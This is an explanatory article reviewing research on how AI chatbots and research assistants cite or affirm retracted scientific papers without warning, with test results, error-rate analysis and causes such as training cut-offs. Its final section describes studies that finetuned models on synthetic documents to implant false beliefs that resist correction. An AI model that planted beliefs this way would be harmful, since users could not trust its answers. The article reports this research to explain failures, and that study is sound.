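# AI chatbots and research assistants that cite retracted scientific papers

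## What goes wrong when an AI tool cites a retracted paper?

AI chatbots and research assistants sometimes base answers on papers that journals have retracted, or formally withdrawn, without mentioning the retraction. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) give two examples from ChatGPT in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. When they asked whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, ChatGPT put forward one study as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed. The study was by Brian Wansink, a former food researcher at Cornell University, and its journal had retracted it in April 2017. When they asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor that restrains immune cells, regulates the immune response, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation". The journal had retracted that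 paper in July 2024.

McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model version or say whether ChatGPT was searching the web, and two prompts are too few to estimate how often the failure occurs. Their cases do show that it still occurred in a widely used chatbot in 2026.

The journals withdrew the two papers for different reasons. Judging by its author, subject and date, the soy paper is one that Wansink and S.-B. Park published in the *Journal of Sensory Studies* in 2002. The *Retraction Statement* (2017) gives the reason as "major overlap" with an article that Wansink, Park and two others had published in 2000. That article, *How Soy Labeling Influences Preference and Taste*, reports that people who saw soy mentioned on a package found the food grainier and less flavorful, although it contained no soy. So the finding ChatGPT passed on was already in print elsewhere. ChatGPT's answer was still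 a poor reply to a request for trustworthy research, because McIntosh and Agrawal track 45 papers by Wansink that have drawn retractions, corrections or other public criticism.

The immunology paper is the worse case. *TIGIT predominantly regulates the immune response via regulatory T cells*, by Kurtulus, Sakuishi and colleagues, has been retracted. According to the journal's notice, an investigation at an Australian research institute found that two parts of the figures likely relied on fabricated or falsified data, and that a third relied on unreliable data. The data for all three came from one of the nine authors. Nobody raised issues with the other data, so some of the paper may well be sound, but a user who took it as authoritative had no way to know that any of it was in doubt.

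### Retractions and the notices around them

Journals can amend published papers in several ways. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), bases the choice on whether an error changes the conclusions. If it does not, the journal publishes a correction, even when the error runs through the whole article. If the error invalidates the results, the journal may have to retract the article.

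An expression of concern is a warning short of retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, revised its guidance in 2025. According to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article on the news site Retraction Watch, editors should now issue one when doubts about a paper are credible but they lack the information to decide, or when an investigation will take several months. It can end in a correction, a retraction or no change, and sometimes it stays in place. Retraction Watch also built the Retraction Watch Database, a hand-curated list of retractions and related notices. Crossref, the registry of scholarly identifiers, distributes the list, which held over 65,000 retractions by mid-2026. Its makers do not call it complete.

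Retracted papers normally stay online. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the ICMJE asks journals to keep retracted articles public, label them as retracted in the abstract, full text and PDF, and link each one to its retraction notice. NISO, a US standards body, defines the notice as a separate publication in its recommended practice *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). This works well enough for a person reading the journal's own page, but it is less safe for software that collects text in bulk, which can pick up the paper without the notice.

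"Retracted and replaced" describes a paper that a journal has withdrawn and republished in corrected form. ICMJE allows this when an honest error led to a major change in the results, the underlying science appears valid, and the new version survives further review. Retraction Watch (2017) covered an example from a JAMA journal, a paper by Wansink on whether Elmo stickers lead children to choose apples. The editor had not considered retracting the paper without replacing it, and would have published the revised version if it had been the original submission.

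These categories matter when reading tests of AI tools because the samples mix them, and failing to warn about a corrected paper is less serious than failing to warn about a fabricated one. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) covers 219 papers with well-publicized problems. Journals had retracted or withdrawn 153 outright. Another 26 were retracted and replaced, 16 carried an expression of concern, and the remaining 24 had corrections, criticism outside the journal or, in one case, a reinstatement.

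### When a retraction undermines the finding

NISO uses COPE's definition of a retraction as a way to alert readers to findings they cannot rely on, but editors also retract papers for other reasons. COPE (2020) listed major error and fabrication, along with plagiarism, undisclosed republication of the same findings, unauthorized use of data, and unethical research. The 2025 guidelines give more detail on deception about who produced a paper, including fictitious authors and paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent papers.

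Thelwall and colleagues group the common reasons for retraction by how they affect the finding. Misconduct and mistakes leave it without reliable evidence. Plagiarism and duplicate publication may not affect it, though they suggest that the reader should cite a different paper. An ethical violation, such as failing to obtain consent, can make a paper unfit for the scholarly record even if its results are fully supported. In their view, whether a chatbot should use such results is a policy choice for its designers.

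In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tallied the reasons recorded for some 12,650 matches to retracted papers in a training corpus. Errors or unreliable results were the most common reason, at 27%. Other reasons included paper mills or rigged peer review (22%), copied or doctored images (17%), plagiarism (11%), duplicate publication (10%), and made-up or falsified data (7%). These shares overlap because one retraction can have several reasons, but at least three-quarters of the retractions involved neither plagiarism nor duplicate publication, so the soy paper is the less typical of the two ChatGPT cases.

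A chatbot that cites a retracted paper can give a true answer and still misstate the evidence for it. A retraction removes one paper's support for a claim, but even if that paper's data were bad, other papers may support the claim independently. An article in The Conversation argues this for Wansink's retracted studies of bowl size, noting that others replicated the effect. It also cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies), which found that people who serve themselves eat 40% more when the plate is twice as large. The article's author helped write that meta-analysis and discloses that it appeared in a journal issue Wansink had co-edited.

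### Two routes into an answer

A retracted paper can reach an answer through retrieval or through the model's memory, which is what its parameters retain from training on a large body of text. Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of a public training corpus, and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Gracia used an AI model to read the text for these checks and considers this the study's main limitation. The study shows that a model can be trained on thousands of retracted papers without any mention of their retraction, but it does not show that any chatbot's answers come from this corpus.

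Some of these errors occur because a paper was retracted after the model's training cut-off, the date after which its training data contain nothing new. GPT-4o mini, the model that Thelwall and colleagues tested, has a cut-off of October 2023, so it cannot have learned of the TIGIT retraction in training. The cut-off does not explain the soy answer, since the journal retracted that paper more than five years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model may be trained on both a paper and its retraction notice but later report the finding without the notice.

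In retrieval, the tool searches the web or a database of papers when the user asks a question, then gives the results to the model. The retraction warning can go missing before the model sees anything. Authors leave copies of their papers on preprint servers and other websites, and the librarian Aaron Tay told MIT Technology Review for *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) that most academic search engines do not check retraction data in real time. The model may also receive the warning and leave it out. Either problem could have produced the answers that McIntosh and Agrawal got.

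The usual way to catch a reference that a chatbot has invented is to look it up. But a user who checks only that a retracted paper exists will be falsely reassured, because it has real authors, a real journal and a working identifier. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, told MIT Technology Review that the chatbot is "using a real paper, real material, to tell you something". The user also has to check whether the paper has been retracted, preferably on the journal's own page, since a copy found elsewhere may lack the retraction label.

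### Four failures that the tests measure

Published tests measure different things. Most attention has gone to unflagged use, where an answer draws on or cites a retracted paper without a warning. Researchers test for this by turning the content of a retracted paper into an ordinary question and checking whether the answer uses or cites the paper. Gu's team used 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok 3, used 93 on stem cells. This situation is the closest to everyday use because the person asking has no reason to suspect a retraction.

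A model can also fail to account for a retraction when asked to judge a paper. Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers from their study and asked it to score each one 30 times by the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. Then they searched the reports for words such as "retract" and "error". The test is indirect, as they acknowledge, because nobody asked the model about retractions, and a paper withdrawn only for duplication might deserve a good score.

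In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models' knowledge of retractions by asking directly whether a journal had retracted each paper. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without web access. The questions covered 161 high-profile retracted papers and 34,070 papers that no journal had retracted. The second group shows how often a model wrongly reports a valid paper as retracted. Without it, a model that answered "retracted" every time would get a perfect score.

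The remaining failure is affirming a retracted paper's claim. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They excluded papers retracted only for duplication or an ethical violation. A chatbot can affirm a claim without citing anything, which leaves the user with no source to look up. This failure is also the hardest to score because, as the bowl-size studies illustrate, good evidence for the claim may exist elsewhere.

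These failures need to be tested separately, because a model that correctly identifies a retracted paper when asked could still cite it later without a warning. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, a 2026 comparison of nine free AI tools, therefore used separate tasks, and found that the tools failed both when giving overviews of a topic and when answering questions about a particular article.

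### Human authors cite retracted papers too

Researchers were citing retracted work long before chatbots existed, though journals tell them not to. PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, for instance, makes authors responsible for checking that they cite retracted articles only to discuss the retraction. Many evidently do not check. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Work published a year or more after the retraction cited 212 of the 397, or 53%. A September 2025 study, *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, similarly reports that 234 (60%) of 388 retracted papers with any citations had gained some after retraction.

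The median number of late citations in Gracia's sample was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. The retractions were not hard to find, since OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that a new flagging system had found scores of retracted papers even in Cochrane reviews, which carefully pool the evidence on medical treatments.

The 53% is not comparable to a chatbot's error rate, because it is the share of retracted papers that were cited at least once after retraction. The share of articles that cite retracted work is much lower. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, found 13,927 biomedical articles from 2024 that cited already retracted work, up from 674 in 2005. The 2024 count is about 1.4% of the biomedical articles published that year. This figure is not a good comparison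 for the chatbot tests either, because they use questions written around retracted papers, and researchers mostly write about other things.

The fairest way to compare chatbots with human authors is probably by the share of citations to retracted papers that acknowledge the retraction. For human authors, that share is about 5%, according to Bakker (2025) in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*. Authors who know of a retraction may often drop the paper instead, and the figure doesn't count them. Even so, a chatbot would do better than the literature it learned from if it flagged more than about 5% of the retracted papers it cites.

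## How often do AI answers use retracted papers without a warning?

In tests run in 2025, AI tools used a retracted paper without a warning in 1% to 86% of cases. Some chatbots did much better than human authors, who acknowledge the retraction about 5% of the time when they cite a retracted paper. When ChatGPT based an answer on a retracted stem-cell paper, it mentioned the retraction about 62% of the time. Four research tools given a different set of papers never mentioned a retraction. The range is wide partly because the questions differed between tests, and partly because some tools rarely found the papers.

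### Five tools, the same 21 papers

In a test published in May 2025, Weikuan Gu's team asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on the content of 21 retracted papers on cancer imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, the answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. For other questions, ChatGPT cited papers that had not been retracted.

The three cautions probably belong to the five cases, which would leave two unflagged answers out of 21, or 10%. If they belong to other answers, the number could be as high as five, or 24%. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher and colleagues write that ChatGPT, in the same study, referenced retracted work without acknowledging it in more than 70% of prompts. The counts rule out that figure, which may instead be the share of answers that did not reference a retracted paper (16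 of 21, or 76%).

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four AI tools advertised for research work with questions based on the same 21 retracted papers. Elicit referenced five of the papers (24%), Perplexity 11 (52%), Ai2 ScholarQA 17 (81%) and Consensus 18 (86%). None of the tools noted any of the retractions.

A magazine ran this check and published only the totals, not the questions or whether anyone asked them twice. The sample of 21 papers also leaves wide margins of error, with 95% intervals of about 11% to 45% for Elicit and 65% to 95% for Consensus. These intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the tools is probably real, at least for cancer imaging in June 2025. The gap did not last long; when the magazine repeated the test on Consensus that August, the tool cited five of the papers.

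### How often a warning comes with the paper

Yao, Gu and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, ran a larger test in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. Each question stated a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. For example, one asked which study concludes that exosomes (tiny packets that cells release) from a certain kind of bone marrow stem cell may help treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

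The correct answer to such a question is the retracted paper, so a chatbot that named it erred only if it left out the warning. The useful figure is therefore the share of answers that included a warning, among those that used a retracted paper.

| Result | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a retracted paper, of 93 | 74 (80%) | 69 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Of those, answers that mentioned the retraction | 46 (62%) | 32 (46%) | 0 |
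| Unflagged answers, as a share of all 93 | 28 (30%) | 37 (40%) | 1 (1%) |
| Answers with an invented reference, of 93 | 5 | 15 | 82 |

Two of these counts differ elsewhere in the study. One passage lists 47 warnings for ChatGPT, which would raise its warning rate to 64%. The study also once lists 53 Grok answers based on retracted papers, which must be an error because ChatGPT and Grok had 59 such papers in common.

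When ChatGPT did mention a retraction, it also explained the reason and told the user to treat the data with caution. Descriptions of the study tend to leave out the warnings. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, cites the study as showing that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted articles. The total is correct, but more than half of the answers behind it (78 of 144) carried a warning.

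Two features of the test may have made warnings more likely than in ordinary use. Yao and colleagues collected papers by searching PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so their sample leans towards clearly labelled retractions. They also asked the questions in long runs. Grok's answers grew more detailed as a run went on, including about retractions, and reset after a pause. Someone who asks Grok a single question would not benefit from earlier ones.

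DeepSeek was the worst of the three chatbots. It has the lowest unflagged rate in the table only because it could hardly find any papers. The researchers also asked about 20 papers that no journal had retracted. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten and linked to relevant articles for all of the second ten. Grok gave the right title for 16 of the 20. DeepSeek identified none and invented references for all 20. The researchers do not say in their methods whether the chatbots were searching the web, but DeepSeek's results suggest that it was not.

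In a small check for false alarms, none of the chatbots described any of the 20 valid papers as retracted. ChatGPT and Grok found valid papers about as often as retracted ones, so there is little sign that either filtered out retracted work.

### When the user asks for an overview

People are more likely to ask what research exists on a topic than to start from a paper's exact conclusion, and Labenbacher and colleagues tested that kind of question. Between June and September 2025, they tried nine free tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited retracted papers listed by Retraction Watch and the five most recent retractions as of May 23, 2025.

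The researchers gave each tool five prompts about each paper. They first asked for an overview of publications on the paper's keywords, then for relevant articles on the same topic. Next, they gave the paper's title and authors and asked for a summary. Finally, they asked whether the paper was retracted, and then why. They ran each prompt twice in every tool, and two of the researchers independently marked the answers as correct or incorrect.

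| Tool | Retracted papers included in overviews without a warning, of 15 | Papers with all five answers correct, of 15 | Questions where repeating changed the mark, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 | 19 |
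| SciSpace | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The main result was the number of papers with all five answers correct. ChatGPT 5 did best, with eight of 15. This standard is demanding because a single wrong answer fails the whole set. An answer also counted as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted. That is fair when the question is whether a paper has been retracted, because a user could easily take "controversial" to mean that the paper still stands. But a tool could fail this standard without ever recommending a retracted paper to someone who asked about a topic.

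The overview column is closer to everyday use, but a tool gets credit whenever the retracted paper is absent from its answer. The tool may have excluded the paper because of the retraction, selected better papers on the same topic, or failed to find it. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these apart.

The researchers later added a control group of unretracted papers to test how well the tools could find a given article from its keywords. The tools found the article in up to 90% of cases, but that figure is the best result and doesn't show how the weaker tools did. The researchers also ran the control on newer versions of the tools, so Copilot's low count of two could still reflect a weak search.

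The sample also includes at least two papers that journals retracted and replaced with corrected versions. One is the 2013 report of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 and published a corrected version with similar conclusions. The other is a study in *The Lancet* of COVID-19 patients six months after they left hospital. Recommending the corrected version of either paper is not an error, but the published scoring rules do not treat these papers separately. In a sample of 15, two papers account for 13 percentage points, which is as large as Copilot's entire score.

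ChatGPT may also have had a small advantage, because the researchers used ChatGPT 4 to generate the keywords. When they had other chatbots do the same, the keywords overlapped by 68% to 78%.

### Research tools and general chatbots

In 2025, general chatbots probably handled retractions better than tools sold for scientific work, although the gap was smaller than the most quoted result suggests.

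That result comes from Labenbacher and colleagues. The six general tools they tested got all five answers right in 40% of cases, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus never did. A tool can score zero on this measure by failing the same question every time. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, a short test by librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center, shows how this can happen. The librarians chose a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025 and asked SciSpace's chat feature whether it had been retracted. It replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper." The librarians concluded that the chat feature had read only the article's text. A tool built this way would struggle with any question about retraction, even if it summarized papers well.

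The research tools and general tools differ less on overviews. The table's figures add up to 20 of 45 cases (44%) in which the research tools included a retracted paper without a warning, and 23 of 90 (26%) for the general tools. ScienceOS and Consensus did no worse than Claude and Perplexity.

Tests with the 21 cancer-imaging papers showed the same pattern. The four tools in the magazine's test referenced retracted papers 51 times in total and never noted a retraction, while GPT-4o referenced them in five answers and apparently gave a warning in three. Some of the difference in use may arise because tools that are better at finding papers also find more retracted ones, but that does not excuse the missing warnings. The two groups of tools are also not clearly separated, since MIT Technology Review counted Perplexity as a research tool and Labenbacher and colleagues counted it as a general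 one.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average these tests into one figure for how often AI answers go wrong. The two tests of GPT-4o show why that would mislead. The unflagged rate is the product of two other rates:

unflagged rate = share of questions where the tool uses a retracted paper × share of those uses without a warning

In the stem-cell test, GPT-4o used a retracted paper without a warning in about 30% of answers (80% × 38%). In the cancer-imaging test, on the natural reading of the counts, it did so in about 10% (24% × 40%). It gave warnings at nearly the same rate in both tests, though the cancer-imaging rate is based on only five answers. The results differ because GPT-4o used retracted papers more often in the stem-cell test, probably in large part because those questions asked for one particular study. An average of the two results would not represent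 either test.

The same formula explains DeepSeek's low unflagged rate, since the first share was close to zero. A test needs to report both rates, along with how often the tool finds comparable unretracted papers. Of the four tests, only the stem cell test did so for each tool.

Other studies use different tasks. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* covers an experiment in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which were retracted. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. That figure can't be compared with the rate at which answers use retracted papers without a warning, because the prompt told the chatbots to look for retractions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with seven of the chatbots three months later, the answers had changed. In the overview test,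 asking Consensus the same question again also changed the mark about a quarter of the time, so a rate based on asking each question once is less stable than it looks.

Because all of these tests started from retracted papers, they cannot show how often an ordinary user will encounter one. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that comes closer to measuring this. It divides the number of retracted papers cited as support without a warning by the number of all citations that support a claim, then subtracts the result from 1. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them to an unflagged retracted paper, would score 0.9. The paper cautions that a high typical score would not be reassuring by itself, because retracted work is concentrated in contested and fraud-prone topics. The score is most informative for questions on those topics.

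### Deep research tools and newer models

Deep research modes, which run many searches and then write a long report, have had very little testing. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the librarian Tay, describes trying them on two papers from 2020. o3 was OpenAI's top model at the time, which puts the test in 2025. One was a *Nature Communications* paper on mentoring in science, whose retraction drew wide attention. The other had errors in its analysis, and its journal retracted it quietly in June 2021.

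The deep research modes from OpenAI and Google's Gemini flagged the retractions of both the well-known paper and the obscure one. For the obscure paper, they found a post on Retraction Watch. The academic tools were less consistent. Ai2 ScholarQA explained the retraction of the well-known paper but summarized the obscure one without a warning. Undermind, another research assistant, flagged the obscure paper's retraction but not the well-known one's.

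Some tools had little chance to use a retracted paper without a warning because they had trouble finding it. Tay could not get Elicit to find the obscure paper, and SciSpace found it only after a search by title with filters for the year and journal. A test that counted only unflagged use would have scored both tools as successes. Two papers are enough to show that searching the open web can reveal a retraction, but too few to show how reliably it does so.

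There appears to be no published test of this kind on the leading models of late 2026. Thelwall's April 2026 study used open-weight models working offline. The ChatGPT answers that McIntosh and Agrawal reported in October 2026 show that the problem persists, but not whether it has become rarer.

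## Do the models know which papers have been retracted?

When models answer from memory, they mostly don't know which papers have been retracted. In tests that Thelwall published in April 2026, the best of three open-weight models recognized 18% of 161 well-known retracted papers as retracted, and the models usually gave the wrong reason for the retraction. They rarely called an ordinary valid paper retracted, but in another experiment chatbots often did so when the paper was by an author with many retractions. Journals had retracted nearly all of the papers in Thelwall's tests before the training cut-off, so the cut-off explains little of the low recognition rate.

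### Quality reports that never mention a retraction

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers. None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. A few mentioned errors, but never the ones that led to the retraction or correction. On average, 73% of the papers scored between 3* ("internationally excellent") and 4* ("world leading").

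Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* describes all 217 papers as retracted, but only about 70% were outright retractions, and some of the others may deserve a good score. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes the sample correctly. Horizons' error makes little difference to the main finding, because ChatGPT's reports on the 150 or so retracted papers didn't mention the retractions.

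Some knowledge of the retractions could still have affected the scores. Thelwall and colleagues read all the reports on the 27 papers that averaged below 2.5*. The reports described 13 of these papers as weak overall and linked five to a controversial topic, such as hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. Both are plausible reasons for a low score and neither concerns the retraction itself, but they don't rule out a hidden effect.

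GPT-4o mini's 610 answers about the 61 claims from retracted papers were mostly positive.

| Answer about the claim | Answers, of 610 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True or probably true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
| Debated | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not established | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
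| False | 7 | 1.1% |

Of the answers, 66% were positive or partly positive. For example, the model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

The 66% is hard to interpret because nobody tested the model on comparable claims from valid papers. It could express doubt about retracted claims more often than about others and still produce this figure. Its answers consistently cast doubt on five of the 61 claims, three of which concerned COVID-19. These doubts seem to reflect information about the subject more than about the papers, since a model can learn from many texts that a COVID-19 treatment is doubtful without learning that a journal retracted a particular study of it.

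### Asking the models directly

Thelwall told Khedkar that the team had not asked GPT-4o mini directly about retractions "because that's not what a user would do". This makes the test realistic, but the results cannot show whether the model lacked the information or just didn't mention it.

In Thelwall's 2026 study, a different set of models was asked directly whether papers had been retracted. All 161 papers had been retracted before October 2023, and the models' training data ran to mid-2024, at least nine months later. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognized 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognized 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognized 19 (12%).

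Even when the models correctly identified a paper as retracted, their explanations were often wrong. They frequently named the wrong journal, and the volume number was almost always wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to data fabrication and reproducibility problems. According to the retraction notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the data processing, and others had questioned the reliability of its electrical resistance data.

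The test may understate what the models hold in memory. They were instructed to answer about each paper "from its title and abstract", and many of the negative answers mentioned only the lack of any sign of a retraction in that text. A model that followed the instruction literally would not have used its memory at all. The prompt also left out the authors' names and the journal, which might have helped a model connect the paper to news of its retraction.

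Journals must have retracted and replaced some of the 161 papers, because the earlier study counted only 153 outright retractions in the whole set. "Not retracted" is an understandable answer for a paper whose corrected version still stands, but the set contained only 26 such papers. Even if GPT OSS missed every one, leaving them out would raise its score only to about 21%.

False alarms were rare. The unretracted papers in Thelwall's comparison group came from eight MDPI journals. When the models had the full text, they wrongly reported a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. With only the title and abstract, as in the test on retracted papers, the rate was about 0.06%. Nearly half of the full-text responses gave no answer or ignored the required format, so these rates describe only the rest. Some false alarms came with elaborate invented retraction notices, including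 one that listed three articles the paper had supposedly copied from.

### Signs of a weak memory

The three models tended to recognize the same papers. All three were right about 14 of the 161. If their answers had been independent, the expected number would be:

161 × 0.18 × 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 0.5

So the correct answers were not lucky guesses. The models had probably learned something about these papers from training data that overlapped.

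The models do not seem to have inferred the retractions from flaws in the papers. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked them whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors in their methods. They answered yes between 58% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and journal. If they had treated apparent errors as grounds for retraction, they would have raised thousands of false alarms.

Alternatively, the models may have learned which topics and authors were connected with a scandal without learning which papers had been retracted. This would also explain why the answers agreed and the reasons were wrong. Thelwall's comparison group cannot rule this out because its papers were not selected for being well known or controversial. A better comparison would use valid papers that resemble the retracted ones.

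### Valid papers by an author with many retractions

The experiment by Metze and colleagues, published in October 2025, makes such a comparison. It used the work of Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's leaderboard. *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua* (Reis, Fago and colleagues, 2025), the group's own summary, describes the list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted, and 32 were valid papers by other people called J. Boldt. The prompt was written as if by an author who had used an old database and feared that some of the references had since been retracted.

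| References | Average share called retracted | Range across 21 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Boldt's retracted papers | 42.7% | 0–94% |
| Boldt's valid papers | 17.8% | 0–54% |
| Valid papers by other J. Boldts | 4.5% | 0–22% |

On these averages, a chatbot would flag about 32 of the 132 references, and about ten of those would be valid papers. The chatbots that found more of the retracted papers also wrongly flagged more of Boldt's valid ones (correlation 0.83), so much of the difference between chatbots may lie in how readily they called a Boldt paper retracted. Chatbots that had learned only that Boldt has many retractions would show the same pattern, but these had learned more, because on average they flagged the retracted papers more than twice as often as the valid ones.

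The chatbots in this test included Perplexity, which searches the web, so the results don't reflect memory alone. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which tested nine tools by asking them directly about retractions, found that web access doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Many of the chatbots advised the user to check PubMed or Retraction Watch, and a few described papers as "worth double-checking". Metze told Retraction Watch that this kind of hedging was useless in practice. That seems right for vague warnings about particular papers, since the user still has to look up every reference, but the advice to consult a database was probably the most useful part of the answer.

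### What the error rates mean for a reference list

A false-alarm rate of 0.11% sounds negligible, but most references in a typical list are valid, so even a low rate can produce a noticeable share of the warnings. Suppose that an author asks a model about 1,000 references, of which ten have been retracted. The expected results are:

- hits: 10 × 18% ≈ 2
- misses: 10 × 82% ≈ 8
- false alarms: 990 × 0.11% ≈ 1

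About one warning in three would be wrong, but the eight misses are a larger problem. Before the check, each reference had a 1% chance of being retracted. A reference that the model passes as valid still has a chance of about 0.8%, so the author learns almost nothing from the check.

A model that flags papers more freely finds more of the retractions but gives many more false warnings. At the average rates from the Boldt experiment, using the 4.5% false-alarm rate for other authors' papers, a model checking the same list would catch about four retracted papers, miss six and wrongly flag 45 others. Results would probably be better for ordinary references, since few of their authors share a name with a notorious one.

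### Retractions after the training cut-off

Retractions that came after a model's cut-off explain few of the failures in these tests. For 14 of the 217 papers that Thelwall and colleagues tested, the main event (a retraction, correction or first criticism) came after GPT-4o mini's cut-off. Six of these had drawn some published criticism or warning before then, so the model could not have learned about the problems with the other eight (4% of the 217). Only three of the 61 claims came from papers retracted after the cut-off. Thelwall's 2026 study excluded late retractions.

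The training cut-off probably matters more in everyday use than in these two studies. Both studies used papers that had received a lot of public attention, and most of the retractions were already old. If a journal retracted a paper last month, the cut-off is enough to explain why a model that isn't searching misses the retraction.

### Training text without the notice

A model may also have been trained on a paper but not on its retraction notice. The best evidence that this can happen on a large scale is Gracia's count of retracted papers in the peS2o corpus, most of which appeared there without any mention of the retraction. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and 145 of a sample of 150 matches were correct. Gracia estimated that the corpus contained 12,229 retracted papers, about a third of those searched for. The share was 48% in health and biology.

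There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. An earlier check of the matching failed, with only 25 of 30 matches correct, although the larger sample then measured the error rate directly. No person reviewed the AI-made readings of the retracted papers. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the study's measurement instrument and has filed patent applications. The count is plausible, since a collection of papers is likely to include some that journals later retracted. Gracia has published the data for others to check.

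Gracia tested whether errors in training data cause wrong answers, using a model trained on EU legal texts that contained errors the EU had since corrected. The model preferred the erroneous wording in 53.0% of cases, slightly less often than the base model it was built from (54.6%). Although this result is about law, it shows why an error in training data is weak evidence about a model's answers.

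Missing notices also seem unlikely to explain the failures on famous papers. Developers train models on much more than papers, and the press and Wikipedia covered many of these retractions. Thelwall and colleagues consider it unlikely that GPT-4o mini had no information about them. Missing notices are a much better explanation for failures on the thousands of obscure papers that journals retract with little publicity.

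### A notice that the model did not connect to the paper

For the well-known papers, the most likely explanation is that the models trained on news of the retraction but did not connect it to the paper or its findings. Thelwall suggests that models may usually fail to retain this information, or may store it but not retrieve it when given a paper's title and abstract.

Experiments show that training a model on false claims can lead it to treat them as true, even when the training documents warn that they are false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned models, or trained finished models further, on documents that told invented stories, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly warned that the stories were false, but the finetuned models answered questions as if they were true. *Negation Neglect* reports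 that for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, the average rate of answers that treated the claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

The same models recognized the claims as false when the documents were in the prompt. Thelwall saw something similar by accident, when three papers in the MDPI sample turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Models given the full text identified them in eight of nine cases. Labels in the prompt also worked well in Gracia's test of corrected laws, but it is difficult to get a model to retain them from training.

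Plausible false claims are also hard to correct once a model has learned them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on a set of false claims, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. Telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly reduced how often it repeated the claims. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Most retracted findings looked plausible enough to pass peer review, so asking a model to double-check its own answer may not help much.

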